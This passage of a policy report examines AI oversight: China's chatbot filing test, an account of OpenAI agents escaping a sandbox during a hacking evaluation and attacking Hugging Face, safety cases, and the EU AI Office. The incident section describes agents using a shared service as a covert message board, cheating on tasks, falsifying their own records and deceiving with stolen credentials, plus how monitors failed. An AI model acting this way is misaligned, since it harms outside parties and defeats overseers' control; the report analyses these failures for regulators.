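Even with better questions, the test would still assess the content of a model's answers. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a pathogen, breaking into computers or escaping human control. A developer could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, and a good model would refuse to answer it. The refusal would show how the model responds to a plain request, but not how much information about nerve gas it contains or whether a jailbreak would extract it.

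The content test measures danger less directly for hacking. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to break into a network, each of which looks like ordinary computer work, and a bank of single questions will not reveal whether it can do this. Testers would have to watch the agent work on a practice network and then decide how much ability is too much.

In a general clause of the 2024 version, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of them. The main text of the 2025 standard does not repeat the clause.

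TC260 addressed these risks in a separate document of September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret it as a sign of growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The framework pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and recommends a national system for assessing AI safety. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the framework also calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

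But the framework doesn't give the CAC a new reason to refuse a filing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first edition, from 2024, as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law, and the second edition keeps the same overall structure. Sheehan and Singer also caution in their Carnegie Endowment article that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China as elsewhere.

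Other measures from 2025 are closer to binding rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a TC260 emergency guide that grades incidents at four levels and specifies when providers should report immediately, such as when a serious incident affects more than 10,000 users. The incidents it mentions, grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, resemble the risks in the filing test. A draft rule on research ethics from August 2025 went further. It would require experts to carry out a second review of work on certain systems, including highly autonomous decision-making systems, and so would rely on expert judgement rather than a pass mark like the one in the filing procedure.

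The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) made the most direct proposal for testing capabilities. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the Zhongguancun Laboratory, which had helped draft both versions of the filing test. The report suggests that some people close to the regulator know what the filing test leaves out, though it represents no country's official position.

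The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

### A gate that models pass once

On a favourable reading, this record counts against the claim that a licence for public chatbots would stop development, because China requires approval before release and still has a fast-moving industry. The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October 2026. In Beijing, officials offer companies individual guidance and say the average filing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC also acts against companies that skip the procedure. A campaign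 in 2025 targeted unfiled models, and another had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports.

However, much of the speed comes from models that never went through the test. Qian found that the registry generally lists a family of models once, when the developer first files it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 was the reasoning model that startled the industry in January 2025. The 2025 standard calls for developers to reassess a model in-house after an important update. Models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad fall outside the registry. The record shows that companies can tolerate a test when they first launch a product, but it is weaker evidence that they could release new versions as quickly if each one needed approval.

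The unfavourable reading is that the CAC tightly controls what chatbots may say but leaves developers to assess their capabilities. The think tank's results on coding models support this reading. The filing test was designed to protect public order, and it may do that fairly well, but passing it is poor evidence that a model is safe in other respects. A company that presented its filing number as proof that its model could not help a hacker would be safety-washing.

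The CAC can keep a product from the public until it passes, a power that British regulators told Parliament they lack. It could add a test of hacking or biological knowledge to the existing filing process, if its institutes could design one and run it on the developer's model. But it would also have to make companies file again for each major version. Otherwise it would test the first and weakest model in each family, and only the developer would test the rest.

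## The Hugging Face breach and the test of claimed control measures

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. A model that OpenAI used only in-house did most of the damage, and China's filing procedure does not cover such models. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that was supposed to contain the agents, so an official who asked about it that spring would probably have received an honest and reassuring answer.

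### Who knew what, and when

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit how a program can affect the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal service, which was connected to the internet so that it could download packages. The isolation failed mainly at this service, which all the sandboxes shared. Agents found they could leave notes for one another in it, and they later exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

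The dates below come from that post and from the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs exchange notes and reach the internet | One internal OpenAI team, in part |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert during a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
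| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service | Security staff and their leaders |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board after OpenAI's repairs | Apparently no one at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
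| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive entry. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly concluded that agents in a hacking test were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but the run continued. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

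OpenAI then learned of its own role almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. An official without access to OpenAI's records could not have known anything before 16 July, and would not have known whom to ask until 21 July.

### What the agents were doing

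The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and the shared package service was one of the few things they could reach.

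*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check on how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

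ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks if the share holds across the set. If only 198 tasks never produced a correct flag, models may have found the flag by other means in about 70 to 160 tasks that could not be solved as intended. These estimates are rough, but an official who read the test score as a measure of hacking skill would want to know how many of the successes came from cheating.

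### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited the safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand, covering which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it and how they cooperated. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed.

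They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents that included the raw chain of thought. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Some agents recognised that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Others refused to take part.

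Kevin Frazier's complaint that the reviewers lacked relevant files applies more to the early visits than to the final report. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records selected with its own search terms. When they pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 more that matched a simple search for the board, some of them duplicates. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in these records accounted for well over 95 percent of the traffic. A sample of 100 can support that conclusion, because if they traced all 100 messages, the true share would very likely be above 97 percent.

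The reviewers' other limits were harder to remove. Many records were millions of tokens long, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR admits that it could not have ruled out deception by these agents. In one episode, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Agents in the attack had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. The reviewers found such falsification in about 7 percent of the records, always as small tests, and could not be certain they had found all of it.

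OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether it considered a removal important, and it reported no important removal that it had not explained. In a footnote, METR wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement during editing. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this pressure. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have felt the same pressure, because it would not have needed an invitation.

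The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. A government deciding whether to let the tests resume would have needed to know all three, but it had only the word of OpenAI and of CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI had engaged to check its findings.

### Who could have demanded the same evidence

On paper, the European Commission probably came closest. It could point to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, but it could not fine developers until about two weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. It was also unclear whether the law applied to the main model, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that come from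 circumventing oversight. The July agents circumvented oversight, but OpenAI could argue that it was testing the model and had not deployed it.

The incident notice that California's SB 53 requires gives officials a description of the incident but no on-site investigator. The federal system of early access to models was voluntary. American prosecutors can obtain warrants and congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but both are slow ways to collect computer records that may be overwritten within days. A hacking prosecution also normally requires a person who intended the hack.

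A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, compared OpenAI's terms with the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash, and suggested compulsory investigations for incidents above a set severity. METR's request is milder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

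In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The White House instead obtained commitments from developers in an accord, and in November OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as a way to meet those commitments, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. So OpenAI still chose its assessors and negotiated what they could see.

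### Telling a control measure from safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting something as evidence of safety when it provides little or none. An official can't detect it by asking whether control measures exist, because OpenAI had a sandbox, security monitoring and an on-call team. Four other things are worth asking for.

A developer should say in advance what would count as failure and how it will respond. Staff can't act on a statement like "the agents are isolated". They could act on a rule that they must stop the run within 30 minutes if any agent reads another's message or connects to an outside address. By that standard, isolation had failed in training by the end of May and in the hacking test by 27 June. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, which requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is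 false. The alarm of 27 June was real, so if the rule had covered it, the run would have stopped two weeks before the attack.

Somebody with no stake in the result should then try to break the scaffold. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. A few days of testing by people is weak evidence that a sandbox will hold against thousands of agents that keep trying for days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which imitates the threat much better. But OpenAI still picks the attacks, reads the results and loses money if it has to delay a run. A government could appoint and pay the testers itself. The testers would also need to be good at containment, since the UK's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during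 its own tests.

The tests also have to cover the configuration in use. OpenAI's customers get a model with classifiers, cautious instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. The July agents had none of these, partly because the test was supposed to measure their full ability. They also had far more computation for reasoning than customers can buy, and agents with more computation were more likely to join the message board. An official would therefore have learned almost nothing about this run from a flawless evaluation of ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off measures that make a model refuse to hack, but that reason doesn't apply to the chain-of-thought monitor, which would not have affected the score. OpenAI used the monitor on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests.

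Finally, the developer should report how often the measure fails. OpenAI says the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The technical report gives a matching figure but attributes it to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary. A relative figure leaves out the failure rate itself. Even if a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, 7 would have remained, and in July one agent was enough to start the board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials.

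OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the monitor should do well on this incident. A more informative test would use escape attempts that the monitor's designers had never seen. If the monitor caught all 60 such attempts, an official could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of attempts like them. The developer would also have to report false alarms, because a monitor that interrupts every run will soon be switched off. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June no one stopped the run.

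OpenAI's confidence in its sandbox before July looks more like a mistake than safety-washing. Its claims about what its other safeguards would have done deserve more suspicion until someone else repeats the experiments. Still, a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to have published the advice its staff gave on 27 June.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Researchers first gave the word "safetywashing" a measurable meaning in AI with a study of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into one capability score. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a rank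 correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a test of honesty. Two of the models have ranks that differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could raise its score on the honesty test just by building a bigger model.

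The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. One common score for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation with capability above 0.9, and another only about 0.2. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

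A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation only undercuts a developer's claim that its safety work produced the improvement. The result also depends on which models are in the sample, and in 2024 most benchmarks asked single questions instead of giving agents days to work. Officials with few specialists can use the method because it needs only a table of published scores, but it can't show whether a sandbox will contain an agent. In July, the danger increased with the agents' persistence and skill, so if a safety score rose with ability, the agents best at escaping would have scored as the safest.

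### Safety cases

A safety case puts the claims, the evidence and the assumptions into one document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A short safety case for a hacking test might claim that the test will harm nobody outside the company. Three invented arguments could support the claim:

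- Agents cannot reach the internet. Outside testers with the same access tried for two weeks and failed. This assumes that the package service has no flaw they missed.
- If an agent gets out, staff will stop the run before it does harm. They did so within 30 minutes in 20 unannounced drills. This assumes that the agent can't tamper with the alarm.
- Agents rarely try to get out. They did so in 1 of every 100 earlier runs. This assumes that the new model and tasks are similar.

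If each of the three layers fails once in 100 runs and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs. But an agent skilled and determined enough to defeat the sandbox is also more likely to defeat the alarm. If the first failure raises the chance of each of the others to one in two, all three fail together once in 400 runs. Evidence about each layer alone could be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to notice the dependence and ask about it.

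Such a document would have made someone write down that the test's safety depended on OpenAI's package service having no unknown flaws, though it would not have revealed the flaws themselves. The alert of 27 June would then have contradicted a written claim and been harder to treat as a nuisance.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would also keep records of agents' activity that the agents cannot alter, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

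In the review procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report identifying weaknesses in the case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines it. A dissent report gives an official a list of weak points written by someone who understands the system, although that person and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI.

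The proposal would not have required a safety case for the July run that attacked Hugging Face, because that run was part of an evaluation and the proposal covers training by reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions.

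OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that companies should prove their safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki, the chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. Officials reviewing a company's safeguards would have to rely on the company's own measurement of whether its model was near a limit.

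The main objection to requiring safety cases by law is that a regulator without experts can only check whether the document is complete. It can confirm that the document contains a claim, some evidence, a dissent report and three signatures. A safety case for the July test could have had all of these and still relied on the package service. Companies would soon learn which headings the regulator looks for and pay consultants to write those sections.

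Judging whether a sandbox will hold does take people who could break one, and a government that requires safety cases has to employ or hire some. But parts of a good safety case can be checked without that skill. If a safety case includes a rule that any contact between agents stops the run, a clerk can compare the time of the first alert with the time the run stopped. For the June run, the clerk would have found an alert on 27 June and agents still working on 4 July. This check requires the company's logs, unaltered and promptly delivered, and in July 2026 an American regulator would have had to ask OpenAI to provide them voluntarily.

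## The European AI Office as an expert regulator

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand developers' records rather than rely on voluntary disclosure. Its formal powers to obtain information and issue orders are far greater than those of any of the British regulators that testified to Parliament, but its AI safety unit had only a little over 40 people in June 2026.

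### One office for all of Europe

The Commission set up the Office in January 2024. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it is the only authority that supervises developers of general-purpose models across the EU. Data protection is split among 27 national authorities, and Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this fragmentation has slowed enforcement. A single office also makes better use of scarce experts. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and 27 countries competing for them might end up with one or two each.

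The Office has many other duties, including helping to develop technical standards, representing the Commission abroad and promoting the use of AI. Since August it has also enforced rules on AI products that developers build on their own models and on AI inside very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Office will share enforcement with national authorities.

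### From a question to a fine

The Office normally starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Office wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

If the answers are inadequate, or if a panel of outside scientists raises an alarm, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Office must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's own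 employees have. METR's reviewers had no such powers after the Hugging Face breach and depended on OpenAI's invitation.

The AI Office can require a developer to turn off logging that would record what testers do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the testers ask and train its next model to answer them well.

The Office can also set a minimum rate for requests to the model. Reliably finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts. If each attempt is an agent task requiring 50 requests, the test needs 1.5 million requests. A developer that allowed 100 requests an hour would comply with a rule that required only access, but the test would take about 20 months. At 10,000 requests an hour, it would take about six days.

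When the Office appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not ban experts with such contracts, which is probably wise because many of the people with experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the developers. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and secure. The developer can object to an appointment.

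CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models in the draft rules in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The worry about security is reasonable, because any copy of the weights that testers take away is another copy that could be stolen. Testing on the developer's own machines reduces that risk but makes it easier for the developer to watch the tests.

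If the Office finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. An EU official who wanted to stop a model like Claude Fable 5 over a weekend would therefore have to name the duty that Anthropic seemed to have neglected, which the US Commerce Department did not have to do in June.

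A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

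Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. Mondaq applies the 3 percent maximum to these cases too, and places the lower figures in an article about AI systems, not models, which probably explains the discrepancy. If the maximum fine for refusing access were a third of that for the violation itself, a developer with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.

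### How many people the Office has

The published staff numbers are easy to confuse because some count the whole Office and others only the people who supervise models.

| Date | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 125 | The whole Office |
| End of 2025 | About 160 | The whole Office, if it filled 35 planned posts |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole Office |
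| June 2026 | More than 40 | The AI safety unit |
| 2027 | About 40 more | Contract posts for enforcement, if the budget allows |
| 2030 | At least 160 | One estimate of the need for supervising models alone |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, is the source for the first two rows. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the June figures, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. The Office grew by about 15 people in nine months, although it had planned to add 35 in about three. It may have filled fewer posts than it hoped, or people may have left as others arrived.

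The think tank Pour Demain produced the 2030 estimate of 160 people that Christoph cites. The whole Office hoped to reach the same number in 2025, but the estimate covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. If all 40 new posts went to the safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have about 80 people, half of what Pour Demain recommends. The regulation and compliance unit also works on models, and it would need another 80 people on that work to make up the difference. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in those two units.

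Both numbers come from people who want a stronger Office, and Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain calculated its figure. Still, the current staff would have to at least double to come close to either.

### Why hiring is slow

The terms of the new posts make them less attractive. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens with a good command of one official language and a working knowledge of a second, and they must pass a multiple-choice selection test. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs due to start in 2027, which the Commission can still postpone or cancel once it knows its budget. An engineer who stays for the full six years must then leave or find another kind of post, even though she may by then know more about supervising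 AI developers than almost anyone else in Europe.

According to Transformer, the Office's earlier job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes. That compares well with a university salary, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to compete. The Office might still attract people who care more about the work than the money, but hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

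Nationality further limits whom the AI Office can hire. Besides the citizenship rule, the Commission faces informal pressure to balance staff from 27 countries. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe has few AI specialists, and that many of the best move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

The most striking delay was in appointing the lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to help the Office test and evaluate models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, about 20 months later, in August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 in that time. The safety unit also had no permanent head in September 2025, when the Office already needed someone to discuss the code of practice with developers.

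But the Office has hired good people. Jan Brauner, the first member of the safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. At least two of the Office's staff left to join the UK institute in 2025.

### The Scientific Panel

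The Commission can avoid some of these obstacles by borrowing experts who keep their existing jobs. It appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), almost a year after inviting applications. Members serve renewable two-year terms and advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them.

The scientific panel's selection rules allow at most three people from any country and favour the under-represented gender when candidates are equally qualified. Unlike jobs at the Office, panel membership doesn't require EU citizenship. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 13 of the 60 members with a nationality from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada.

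Panel members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and their declarations of interest are public. These rules guard against financial ties to developers better than against ties to the Office. Abate, the Office's scientific adviser, was also on the panel's list in November 2026. He can't decide much as one of 60 members, but the panel would look more independent without him, since it is supposed to warn the Office.

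The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office about a systemic risk. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), more than half of the members must vote for an alert, or at least 31 when all 60 seats are filled. They must give reasons and send the alert through a secure channel. An alert allows the Office to evaluate the model, and it can lead the Commission to classify a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk.

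The Office doesn't have to act on an alert and can ask questions without one. An alert is therefore most useful when the Office has overlooked a model or is reluctant to confront its developer, because officials would struggle to explain ignoring a reasoned warning from 31 specialists. Alerts are less suited to emergencies, since most of the specialists are academics with other work to do, and getting 31 people to agree on a text could easily take longer than the three days OpenAI's agents spent attacking Hugging Face.

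On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, on whether people can still monitor models and on AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert.

### The first requests

The Office used its new powers within a month, sending AI companies its first requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who dealt with the Office on behalf of developers, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's public post about the letters that weekend.

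The AI Office sent two sets of letters, according to Mondaq, and only one was about safety. It went to developers of the most advanced models and asked how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but the safety inquiry was smaller than that number suggests.

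The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq says, however, that ignoring a request about a general-purpose model can lead to a fine. Virkkunen later said that all the companies had answered, so the distinction made no difference in practice.

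Two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had already given the Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient before it sent its formal requests. On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

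The Commission was asking these basic questions almost four months after the Hugging Face attack. The law already requires developers to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

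By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, although legally it was not yet one. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

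The Commission's legal position is uncertain. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission might have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than with the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It also has to consider how President Trump might react, since he has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

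This pace is not unusually slow for the EU. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the EU's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether legal power can replace staff

A regulator with strong powers can make companies do much of its work, so 40 specialists who can compel answers may learn more than 400 who rely on voluntary cooperation. The developer has to write the documentation, describe its security measures and run its own evaluations, and it risks a large fine if it misleads the Office. People inside a company can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

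The Office can probably read the answers it requests if ten specialists work on nothing else, although the opposing view is that developers can easily produce more than it can read. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that ten developers each send 500 pages and a specialist can check 25 pages a day. Ten specialists could then check everything in four weeks. In practice, the same unit also has to handle incident reports and prepare evaluations. On 9 November, 11 weeks after the letters went out, the Office was still analysing the replies. This delay is only weak evidence that it has too few readers, because the companies needed some of that time to write their replies.

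Testing models takes far more people than reading about them. Suppose the ten developers each release four important versions a year, and five specialists need eight weeks to evaluate one properly. Testing all 40 versions would take 1,600 person-weeks a year, or about 36 full-time staff, which is almost the entire safety unit. Testing a quarter of them would take nine people. If developers couldn't predict which versions the Office would choose, they would have a reason to prepare every version for testing. Legal power can therefore let a small staff influence more models than it tests, but the Office still needs at least nine people who are skilled enough to find what the developers missed.

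Legal power is least useful when the developer doesn't have the evidence either. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing, and a company can't report an incident that nobody there has noticed, even under threat of a fine. To find such an incident, the Office would have to send people to look through the raw records or test the model. It has had the power to do this since August, but according to the spokesperson on 4 December, it had done no more than send questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

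## The British and American AI testing institutes

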